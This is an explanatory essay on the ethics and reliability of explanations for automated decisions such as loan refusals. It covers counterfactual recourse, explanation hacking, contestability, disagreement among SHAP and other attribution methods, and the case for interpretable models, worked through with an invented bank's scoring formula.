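The invented bank's applicant has a score of 3 and needs 5. She could reach 5 with €10,000 more income or about €6,667 less debt. To decide which option is nearer, the bank needs a rule for comparing a euro of income with a euro of debt. One common distance measure multiplies each change by a weight and adds up the results.

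| | Distance if she earns €10,000 more | Distance if she owes €6,667 less | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every euro counts alike | 10,000 | 6,667 | Pay off debt |
| A euro of repayment counts double | 10,000 | 13,333 | Earn more |

The second row might suit an applicant who has no savings and can repay her debt only from what is left after rent and food. The advice changes once a euro of repayment is weighted more than one and a half times as heavily as a euro of extra income. The right weight depends on how hard each change would be for her, which the bank cannot find in its model, so calling one change the "nearest" involves a value judgment.

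Which approval is nearest also depends on how the bank measures distance. If it counts every euro alike but measures in a straight line, as on a map, the nearest approval combines about €3,077 more income with €4,615 less debt.

Wachter and colleagues recognised that the right distance measure depends on the case, and thought that several different counterfactuals would often be more informative than the nearest one. Even so, *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that the vast majority of work on individual cases has considered only one type of counterfactual, the closest input with a different outcome.

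### What the advice takes for granted

Developers often set the weights by comparing each change with how much that feature varies among past customers in the training data. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that this variation is a poor guide to how hard a change would be for a particular person. Another year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of extra annual income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice.

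This is one of four assumptions they criticise. Another is that each feature corresponds to an action that leaves the other features unchanged. Someone can raise her income by changing jobs, but that also resets her length of employment, which a lender may count. If she waits for a pay rise instead, both figures improve. Even the invented bank's simple formula has this problem. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays €10,000 more but has to borrow €5,000 for a car to get there. She has followed the advice about income exactly, but her score is 2 × 4 − 3 × 1.5 = 3.5, and the bank refuses her again.

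The advice also doesn't take other parts of her life into account. A lender might recommend that she stay in her job when she wants to move to one with better health insurance. If the lender recommends only a higher income and less debt, she may change jobs without knowing that this will count against her.

The last assumption is that the model stays the same, responds consistently to changes and gives only yes-or-no answers. But lenders regularly retrain their models. If the bank raises its threshold from 5 to 6 while the applicant is working towards an income of €40,000, she will reach the old target and still be refused. Wachter and colleagues suggested that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise the lender must keep. The bank would then carry the risk of a recession in the meantime. That seems fairer to an applicant who spent two years following its advice, but it would also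 give the bank a reason to offer less advice.

A model can also respond inconsistently. For example, it might favour people who have been in their job for two to four years but not those who have stayed for five, so an applicant who waits too long would lose the advantage. Interest rates also vary, so a bank that explains how to get a loan has to choose which rate to aim for. Barocas and colleagues point out that it could choose the most profitable one.

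*Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) points out that the best advice for each applicant may not work for everyone at once. Most research considers only one person seeking advice from one provider. Suppose the bank can fund 50 more loans and tells 200 refused applicants to pay off some debt. Even if they all do, at most 50 will get a loan.

To give an applicant advice that respects her choices, the bank would have to intrude on her privacy, by learning about things such as her health, family and plans, and decide what is good for her. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. People do tell their lawyers such personal details, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for companies that explain their decisions. They also want lenders, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate explanations. This much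 smaller change would let outsiders see, for example, that the invented bank treats a euro of debt like a euro of income.

### Advice within a person's reach

Recourse is worth improving because a refusal can disrupt much more than one purchase. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to take a better job, and the job to support her family. In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse supports "temporally extended agency", the ability to make and carry out long-term plans. They think recourse is valuable because it helps people across many possible circumstances, not just by luck in one.

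Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, propose a standard for good advice drawn from the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed. On this approach, what matters is people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do and be things they have reason to value. Money and other resources do not guarantee these opportunities, because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Two applicants may have identical incomes and debts, but if one has a disability or looks after small children, she may be unable to take on the extra shifts that the other could.

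By this standard, good advice is advice that the person has a real opportunity to follow. A change can be physically possible without being a real opportunity. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien describe a woman who could get more education but whose community would frown on it. Satisfying people's preferences is not enough either, since people can prefer options that are closed to them.

A bank rarely knows what an applicant can do, so Sullivan and Verreault-Julien recommend offering several options that differ in how long they take and what resources they need. One option might take a few months of intense work, while another might take two years of small repayments. In a survey of 60 recourse algorithms, only 16 were designed to give diverse advice. Most researchers also measure diversity as the numerical distance between options, which may not capture the differences that matter to applicants.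 "Earn €10,000 more" and "earn €5,000 more and owe €3,333 less" differ numerically, but a single parent may find both impossible for the same reason.

Too many options can overwhelm people, so someone still has to choose which ones to show the applicant. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien warn against leaving out difficult options, because the bank may underestimate the applicant, or she may come to believe that she can't do something she could have done. This is a good reason to give her a short, varied list rather than a single "nearest" answer. But offering even an excellent list assumes that the applicant, rather than the bank, should change.

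### Explanation hacking

In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that researchers have been too quick to treat recourse as the ethical ideal. They imagine a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. His age counted most, and the counterfactual about age is the nearest. But he cannot become younger, so a method designed to provide recourse will give him the counterfactual about debt and income. He may find this helpful, but he won't learn that the bank held his age against him, which he might have been able to challenge.

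They compare this to a fire that spread quickly because a landlord had used flammable materials, against safety regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept fountains along their walls instead of furniture and books. This would give them something to do differently in their next flat, while shifting responsibility away from the landlord. When a bank's model is at fault, its advice to a refused applicant can shift responsibility away from the bank in the same way.

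A complex model may allow thousands of counterfactuals for one decision. "Explanation hacking" means searching through them for one that suits somebody's interests. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare it to p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one produces a statistically significant result. Both can happen without any intent to deceive. A company that tailors explanations to its stakeholders may give the applicant an encouraging explanation and the regulator a reassuring one, and the two may conflict.

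Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would let companies give advice, as long as they label it as a recommendation and always explain the core reasons for the decision. They also want developers to "pre-register" their methods and assumptions, as scientists do with planned analyses, and to keep to them even when a user will not like the result.

Pre-registration would stop the bank from picking a convenient counterfactual for each applicant, but the bank could still design the rule for selecting them to suit itself. For example, it could commit to mentioning only features that people can change, which would hide the role of age in every case. Auditors would have to assess the rule, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want them to look for such biases.

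It is also unclear how to identify the core reasons. Official guidance on US credit law lets lenders choose their main reasons by comparing an applicant with the average applicant. The invented applicant's income compares worse with the average than her debt does, so the bank would name income. But if a one-euro change in income counts the same as a one-euro change in debt, the smallest change that would get her approved is a reduction in debt. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they have no method for finding core reasons and that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool for finding them.

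### Four levels of contestability

An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the bank was right about her and tries to become a better borrower, while one who contests the refusal claims that the bank was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish four claims that an applicant contesting a refusal might try to establish, which the table lists from strongest to weakest.

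| Level | What it means for a refused applicant | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would in fact repay the loan | Relevant facts that the bank did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true data make repayment likely enough to meet the bank's threshold | Errors in her data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| "Somewhere contestability" | The model makes a wrong decision for some person with similar data | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with sound intuitions |
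| "Somewhere inaccuracy" | The model misjudges the probability for some person with similar data | LIME, combined with sound intuitions |

Only the top two levels give the bank a reason to reverse its decision. Both are based on the bank's own standards, which are its aim of lending to people who will repay and the amount of risk it has chosen to accept. Freiesleben and colleagues think this makes their account useful in practice, since most disputes never reach a court and a bank can hardly reject its own standards. The account does not cover an applicant who thinks the bank's threshold is unfair. Her dispute is about inductive risk, and better evidence about her finances will not settle it.

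XAI methods can seem to reveal mistakes when their explanations conflict with common sense. In a dataset of German credit cases, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom their model refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. This counterfactual violates people's expectations that similar applicants will get the same decision and that a larger request will reduce the chance of approval. LIME, which fits a simple model near one case, also showed that asking for more money helped this applicant.

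The model is very probably wrong somewhere, but it might be right to refuse 1,344 and wrong to approve 1,382. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general point with an artificial model that has one input, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals x, and the bank wants to approve people whose probability is above 50 per cent. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it rises too steeply and then falls when it should keep rising. The table applies this model to seven applicants.

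| x | True probability of repayment | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.49 | 49% | 98% | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.55 | 55% | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.74 | 74% | 52% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40% | Refuse | Approve |

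Suppose the applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that the bank would have approved her at 0.26. She correctly concludes that the model treats similar people inconsistently, but her refusal is right and the approval at 0.26 is the mistake. The applicant at 0.80 learns that the bank would have approved her at 0.74, and her refusal is wrong. Both applicants have the same kind of evidence, so neither can tell from it whether the bank has wronged her.

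LIME provides even weaker evidence. At 0.60, it shows that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although people with a higher x are more likely to repay. The estimates are therefore wrong, but every decision between 0.50 and 0.70, including the one at 0.60, is right.

Anchors is a method that searches for a rule under which the model almost always makes the same decision. For the applicant at 0.55, it could report that the model approves everyone between 0.26 and 0.74. Somebody who knows that people below 0.50 should be refused can see that this rule is wrong, for instance at 0.49, even though the approval at 0.55 is correct.

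These results assume that the person's intuitions are sound, but they may not be, since a lender can have a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old. The results show that a conflict with intuition cannot prove that a decision is wrong, but they do not show how often such a conflict accompanies a wrong decision. The German example doesn't show this either, because Freiesleben and colleagues searched all the refused applicants for the most extreme case and deliberately used an overfitted model, one that had learned the quirks of its training data. The model was right in about 68 per cent of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent.

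### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Errors in the applicant's data are the simplest of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues consider strong enough. Suppose the invented bank recorded a debt of €10,000, but the applicant owes €3,000. Her score should be 2 × 3 − 3 × 0.3 = 5.1, which is above the threshold, so the bank should have approved her under its own rule. The bank could object only by questioning its own model. But if her true debt were €4,000, her score would be 4.8 and the refusal would stand. She therefore needs to see her data and find out whether correcting it would change the result. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend "what-if access", which lets people test a limited number of alternative inputs.

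A decision can also be open to doubt when equally good models give different results for the same applicant. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that determine its starting point. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but give different results for individuals. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 60 would refuse the applicant while 40 would approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong. If her data are correct and the bank has no good reason to prefer one model, it had at least a 40 per cent chance of using one that was wrong about her.

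This is a serious reason to doubt the refusal, but most of the models still support it. The doubt seems a better reason to have a person review the case than to reverse the decision automatically. The bank could also influence the result by choosing which models to compare, so Freiesleben and colleagues want it to sample them at random, without looking at the applicant's data.

The third kind is "overruling evidence", facts that the model did not consider. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The loan applicant might show that she has paid her rent on time for ten years. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that considering more evidence does not, on average, make the bank's decisions wrong more often, provided that the bank uses the evidence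 as well as possible.

The proof works only if the bank considers both kinds of error equally bad. Suppose a bank considers a default five times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and so requires a probability of repayment of about 83 per cent. It approves 100 applicants who each have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, and 10 of them default. New evidence then divides them into 50 who are certain to repay and 50 with an 80 per cent chance. The bank refuses the second 50, of whom 40 would have repaid. Wrong decisions rise from 10 to 40, but the bank is better off by its own measure, because it considers 10 defaults as bad as 50 wrongful refusals. More evidence can therefore leave applicants worse off as a group, even though it helps the bank reach its goals.

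An applicant who contests a refusal can choose to submit only the evidence that helps her, so she does not face this risk. But the bank probably has no model that includes rent payments. She has to persuade somebody that her payments matter enough to change the decision, and the outcome may depend on how well she negotiates.

All this would cost deployers money, because they would have to train several models that are all accurate and fair, answer queries and read what applicants send them. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest decisions means little without such evidence, and that a company that cannot provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. They also argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to that evidence.

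### Errors that counterfactuals can reveal

Huang and Grote require only evidence strong enough to trigger a review, rather than evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. A suspicious counterfactual may meet this standard even if it cannot prove that the decision was wrong, so their account is compatible with the results of Freiesleben and colleagues. They consider three kinds of error.

Counterfactuals are most useful for revealing discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that the company would have interviewed him had he been white, he has a strong reason to demand a review. This holds even if race was not the main reason for the rejection, or if a smaller change would also have got him the interview. Huang and Grote think that explaining the core reasons, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose, is not enough, because an applicant's race may have made the difference even if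 his work experience counted for more.

But to contest the decision, the applicant needs the right counterfactual. She might still have been refused as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but approved as a white man. The company would have to check every combination of changes, and the number of combinations grows quickly, from 3 for two yes-or-no features to 1,023 for ten. The applicant may also need other evidence. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after a personality test, would have had to show that his bipolar disorder caused his low score and did not affect his work.

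Counterfactuals can also show that a generally accurate model does not fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual that the model would not have given him this rating if he ate meat. The pattern is sensible because vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. He has to know a good deal about nutrition and his illness to notice this.

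Counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in the data. If the invented bank tells the applicant that she would have qualified with a debt of about €3,333, and she owes only €3,000, she will see at once that something is wrong, but she won't if it tells her instead that she would have qualified with an income of €40,000. Whether she discovers the mistake depends on how the bank weighs income against debt when it looks for the smallest change that would get her approved. It would be much easier for the bank to show her the data and ask whether they are correct.

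### Repeated queries, gaming and secrecy

Since no single counterfactual will suit everyone, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Behm could have asked whether the outcome would have changed with a better test result, and then with a different race. The company could not have decided which counterfactuals he saw, and he could have used what he knew about himself without telling the company everything.

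People do not always know what to ask, just as a patient may not realise which of her habits is causing her headaches. Huang and Grote suggest that model cards, short documents that describe how a model performs, should also list the features that usually matter most. They also suggest providing caseworkers, as Vredenburgh proposed, to help people choose their questions.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh oppose interactive tools that let people flip through counterfactuals, because such tools make explanation hacking easier. This is a good objection when a company uses the tool to justify its model, but less so when an applicant uses it to search for a fault. If the model would have approved her had she been a man, that is a problem no matter how many other questions she asked first. The objection has more force when she is looking for any oddity at all. With enough queries, she could probably find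 one in most models, such as that the bank would have approved a slightly larger loan, and it would show only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case.

Deployers have two other worries. The first is that applicants could reconstruct the model. If the invented bank answered each query with a score, somebody who knew that the formula was a weighted sum of two inputs could work it out with three well-chosen queries. Answers of "approved" or "refused" reveal less, but ten of them can narrow the possible range for a cut-off from €10,000 to about €10. Limiting each person's queries helps, although a thousand applicants with five queries each could pool 5,000 answers. The second worry is about privacy. Huang and Grote point out that queries can expose sensitive information, and that methods for protecting privacy work only if the number of queries is limited. They accept that a limit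 also makes it harder to find evidence, and would set it according to how much is at stake.

The other worry is gaming, such as moving a debt to a relative before applying again. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien see no problem with this from the applicant's point of view, since it helps her get what she wants. They regard any reasons to prevent it as separate from her well-being. But if gaming leads to more defaults, the bank may raise its interest rates or its approval threshold for everyone. Huang and Grote note that people who are already privileged find it easier to game a system, so gaming can increase inequality.

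Barocas and colleagues expect companies that worry about these risks to give people little freedom to explore. But they note that some businesses already offer interactive tools, such as Credit Karma's credit score simulator.

The deployer has much more reason to worry about open-ended exploration than about queries that test a specific mistake. An applicant who can prove that she owes €3,000 needs only one query to learn whether the bank would have approved her with that debt. She doesn't need her exact score, and she cannot game the answer because she has to document the debt. Testing for discrimination takes more queries, but these vary features such as race and gender, so she learns little from them about how to manipulate her next application.

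An independent caseworker could look for less predictable errors by running many queries in confidence and passing on only the results that support a challenge. This would protect the formula better than giving every applicant free access, but it would be expensive. If the bank paid the caseworker, applicants would also have reason to doubt her independence.

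## One refusal, several conflicting explanations

A refusal letter usually gives only a few reasons, so somebody has to decide which inputs counted most. Feature attribution is a common way to do this. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, such as the invented bank's loan formula, each input contributes

weight × (the applicant's value − the comparison value)

and the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the comparison score. The refused applicant's income of 3 and debt of 1, in tens of thousands of euros, have weights of 2 and −3. The bank could compare her with everyone who applied or only with those it approved.

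| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | €40,000 | €10,000 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 | −3 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| Approved applicants | €35,000 | None | 2 × (3 − 3.5) = −1 | −3 × (1 − 0) = −3 |

When she is compared with all applicants, her income explains the refusal and her debt plays no part, but when she is compared with approved applicants, her debt is the main reason. Her file, the model and her score are the same in both rows, and the arithmetic is correct in both.

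US credit law allows lenders to choose between comparisons like these. *Comment for 1002.9*, official guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, accepts a comparison with either the average applicant or people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The invented bank's approved applicants have no debt, so one who scores exactly 5 must earn €25,000. Compared with that person, the refused applicant's income contributes 2 × (3 − 2.5) = +1 and her debt −3. Her income therefore counts against her under one accepted method and in her favour under the other. The comment forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, but which reasons are principal depends on the method.

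Explanations that use different comparison groups answer different questions. *Do not explain without context* (2021) illustrates this with a borrower who defaulted although a credit model's prediction for him was close to the median. The importance of each input changed depending on whether he was compared with all customers, those who had repaid or those who had defaulted. After a default, the bank wants to know why the model did not predict a higher risk, whereas a refused applicant wants to know why she did not get the loan.

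### Shapley values in more complex models

In the loan formula, an extra €10,000 of debt always lowers the score by 3 points. In a more complex model, the effect of debt may depend on income. Suppose such a model gives a comparison applicant a score of 10. If we replace only her income with the refused applicant's, her score falls to 8. If we replace only her debt, it falls to 9, and if we replace both, it falls to 3. Replacing her debt lowers the score by 1 point if we do it first and by 5 points if we do it after replacing her income.

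SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each input's effect over every possible order of replacement. Income's effect is the average of −2 and −6, which is −4, and debt's is the average of −5 and −1, which is −3. Together they account for the whole 7-point difference.

This rule gives exactly one answer, but only after someone has chosen which values to use for comparison. *RelShap* (2026) points out that computing Shapley values in practice requires choosing both the background data and the combinations of inputs to evaluate. Some combinations make no sense, such as one person's credit card balance with another's credit limit and a third person's percentage of credit used. *RelShap* proposes excluding these, but many valid comparison groups remain.

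The choice of comparison group can affect the explanation for a refusal more than errors in the model do. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and trained a model made of many small decision trees, which refused the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants. They compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had narrowly passed, and repeated the experiment five times with new data. Choosing the 50 people for their similarity to the refused applicant instead of at random changed the main reason for refusal in 32 per cent of cases, while replacing the model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed it in only about 7 per cent.

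The table shows one of these applicants. She was using 53 per cent of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards, and had recently fallen at least 90 days behind on an account. Positive numbers count against her.

| | 50 random people who just passed | 50 similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revolving credit in use | 53% | 27% |
| Share with a payment at least 30 days late | 54% | 100% |
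| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total difference in estimated risk (log odds) | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, so late payments explained much less of the difference. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was especially large. But the case shows that asking for the "most similar" comparison is not a neutral solution, because whatever the applicant shares with the group tends to drop out of the explanation.

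### The disagreement problem

Researchers had already found that attribution methods often conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They were less concerned about differences in the numbers than about whether the methods picked different top features, ranked features differently or disagreed on whether a feature counted for or against an outcome. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

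The researchers then compared six methods on data about defendants, borrowers, news articles and photographs. Two of the methods were LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. The other four used gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. The amount of disagreement varied widely:

- For a neural network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders.
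- For news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position.
- For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions of the image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

Disagreement also tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for simpler models, and stronger for the credit data, which had 20 features, than for the defendant data, which had seven.

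In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for why a model had rated a defendant as high-risk. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time it was an option, and the least popular method 7 per cent. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third whether the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements at work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the disagreements. Only two suggested measuring something like faithfulness.

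Choosing the explanation that matches one's intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness and can hide a problem. One participant noticed that a method highlighted only age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. Someone who preferred the more familiar explanation could have missed it.

However, disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong. Even the loan formula produces it.

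| Method | Income | Debt | What the numbers mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −3 | Change in score for each extra €10,000 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | −3 | Contributions compared with someone who has no income and no debt |
| SHAP, using all applicants | −2 | 0 | Contributions compared with the average applicant |

Debt is the largest factor in the first row. Income is the largest in the other two, but it helps the applicant in one and hurts her in the other. All three rows are correct, and a lender that reported any of them as simply "the importance of each factor" would mislead her.

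In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli and colleagues compare four gradient-based methods to show how such technical differences change what a method assumes an explanation is. The plain gradient method assumes that an explanation exists in the model and that we can calculate it. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, also assumes that an explanation exists, but its developers justified it by how well it located objects. Layer-wise relevance propagation defines an explanation as a set of contributions that approximately add up to the output, and its developers supported it mainly with visual evidence. Integrated Gradients explains an input only relative to a reference point, so under its assumptions a refused applicant has no explanation until somebody chooses whom to compare her with.

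A test suited to one method may therefore be unsuitable for another. We cannot fault Integrated Gradients for failing to find the one true reason for a refusal, because it does not assume that there is one. Mattioli and colleagues base their classification on the papers that introduced the methods, and acknowledge that people may later justify a method differently. They treat a version of SHAP as less relative than Integrated Gradients because that version takes its reference points from the training data. The loan example casts doubt on this distinction, since both sets of reference points, all applicants and approved applicants, can come from the same training data.

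### Different reasons from the same method

Even a bank that always uses SHAP with the same comparison group may get different reasons each time it explains the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whom a credit model refuses a loan with high confidence. In one run, SHAP's top three reasons are the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, with the same model and the same information about Alice, they are her savings, her current account and her credit history. The reasons differ because exact Shapley values usually take too long to compute, so the software estimates them from a sample of background records, and the second run used a different sample.

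The researchers ran SHAP five times per person on four datasets, using 100 background records each time. In a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs on the same neural network gave different top reasons 42.9 per cent of the time. A more sophisticated sampling method reduced this to 32 per cent. But in the smaller German credit dataset, the usual top reason stayed first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs, so Alice's case is not typical of that data.

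The explanations ranked the contributions differently but barely differed by a standard measure of distance, probably because many contributions were so close in size that tiny changes reordered them. Whether such explanations count as stable depends on who uses them. A developer may care only about the sizes of the contributions, but an applicant who receives a list of reasons will care about the order. Hwang and colleagues therefore call how to evaluate explanations a normative choice, meaning that it depends on which failures people consider important.

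A bank can reduce this kind of disagreement by using more background records or combining several runs. One set of explanations for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person, so a few extra runs for one refused applicant would take little time. When the researchers condensed the background data into a few typical records, the results varied much less between runs but often differed considerably from those based on the full data. The bank also has to choose whether to compare Alice with all applicants or only with successful ones, which more computing cannot settle.

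### When an explanation reveals something about the model

An attribution can be correct and stable and still tell people little about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from what someone already knows about a model, including its prediction for one person. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat a random sample of other people.

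Suppose the refused applicant learns that, compared with all applicants, her income contributed −2 and her debt 0. If she knows that the model is a weighted sum and that the average income is €40,000, she can work out that income's weight is 2. She learns nothing about the weight of debt, because her debt is average. But if the model could be arbitrarily complex, the same two numbers would be compatible with almost any treatment of other people, even people very similar to her.

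Günther and colleagues prove that, for several popular methods, whether an explanation is informative depends on what is already known about the model. SHAP explanations are informative if the model is a decision tree of limited depth, but not if the tree could be any size. Gradient explanations are uninformative for arbitrarily complex smooth functions, but become informative if the model's output cannot change too sharply. Giving people more explanations does not solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

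Explanations of complex models can still be useful despite these results. A counterfactual identifies one change that would have got the applicant the loan, and that may be all she wants to know. But the results make it doubtful that anyone could judge whether a model treats people fairly from a few explanations of individual decisions. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about the model itself, such as a guarantee that small changes in the inputs cannot change its output much.

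### Who should choose the explanation

Conflicting explanations can be useful clues when developers are looking for a fault in their own model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this a cooperative context, because everyone wants the model to work. A loan refusal is an adversarial context. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank has a reason to prefer one that is hard to challenge.

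The bank can choose the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and the comparison group. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data when they used a common type of opaque model. They also trained a linear model and a more complex one on medical data. The two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions were the same. Tests can exclude explanation methods that ignore the model, but Bordt and colleagues argue that no test can show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct.

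A deployer can deliberately select explanations that conceal unfairness, but self-interest can also influence an honest choice. Suppose customers have complained that the invented bank penalises debt too heavily. Its staff may sincerely think that all applicants are the natural comparison group, and they will have little reason to reconsider if the refusal letter then cites the applicant's income rather than debt. The bank should therefore not have sole control over the choice.

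One remedy is for the law to set a standard for which group a refused applicant is compared with. People who just passed seem a better default than all applicants, because the explanation should help show why the applicant fell short. If the invented applicant were compared with all applicants, she would be told that her income was too low, although people with lower incomes got loans. Even the comparison with people who just passed is not advice, since earning €10,000 more would also have got her the loan.

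The standard would have to be precise. The US rules accept two methods that can give opposite answers, and even "people who just passed" can mean a random group of them or those similar to the applicant. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) says refused applicants are commonly compared with someone who has nearly the best possible values, and that medians would arguably be more reasonable. It also warns that changing the reference point for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers. A fixed standard prevents the bank from choosing whatever suits it in each case, but a poor one would give every refused applicant a poor explanation.

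Another remedy is to show several explanations side by side. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how much the results vary across repeated runs instead of presenting one run as the explanation. This helps an auditor, but a refused applicant may not know what to do with five rankings when even data scientists struggle to choose between two. According to the CFPB's comment, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. Two clearly labelled comparisons could still fit in a short letter: "You earn less than our average applicant. People who just qualified earned less than you but had no debt." Somebody would still have to choose which comparisons to include.

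A regulator, an ombudsman or the applicant's own adviser could make that choice instead. They would need access to the model and suitable comparison data, which the bank may want to keep secret. An outsider does not share the bank's interest in a convenient answer, but must still make a value judgment about which question matters. The applicant is often best placed to say what she wants to know, so she could receive the standard comparison first and then ask for another.

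*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This may make developers' work easier, but two methods can agree on an explanation that is inaccurate or based on the wrong comparison group.

### The case for interpretable models

The most radical remedy is to stop using opaque models for important decisions. Bordt and colleagues think this is the only solution for anyone unwilling to give the deployer any discretion. The best-known argument for it is in Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, we could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the person reading it may not know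 which.

Rudin claims that interpretable models can match opaque ones in accuracy, particularly when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or debt. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. In data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

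A short list of inputs also makes mistakes less likely. If staff have a 1 per cent chance of error on each factor they enter, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three factors.

The German credit models that Krishna and colleagues trained add some support. Logistic regression, a fairly simple method based on a weighted sum, was right in 74 per cent of test cases. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right in 75 per cent, and a neural network in 70 per cent. With only 200 test cases, these differences mean little, but they give no reason to prefer the neural network. The argument is weaker for images and text, where the inputs are pixels or words. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in image recognition, though she thinks some forms of interpretability are possible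 there without losing accuracy.

Companies have reason to resist interpretable models because they can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but would find it hard to sell three rules that anyone can copy. Good interpretable models can also take more expertise and computing to build. Rudin therefore considers two possible legal requirements. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well, though she warns that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful systems. The weaker one would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

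The weaker requirement seems a sensible minimum for credit scoring because it would show what customers gain, if anything, from an opaque model. But a company that wants to sell its opaque model has little reason to try hard to build a good alternative, so regulators would need to let outsiders try too. People would also have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies an opaque model, a value judgment on which lenders and applicants may differ.

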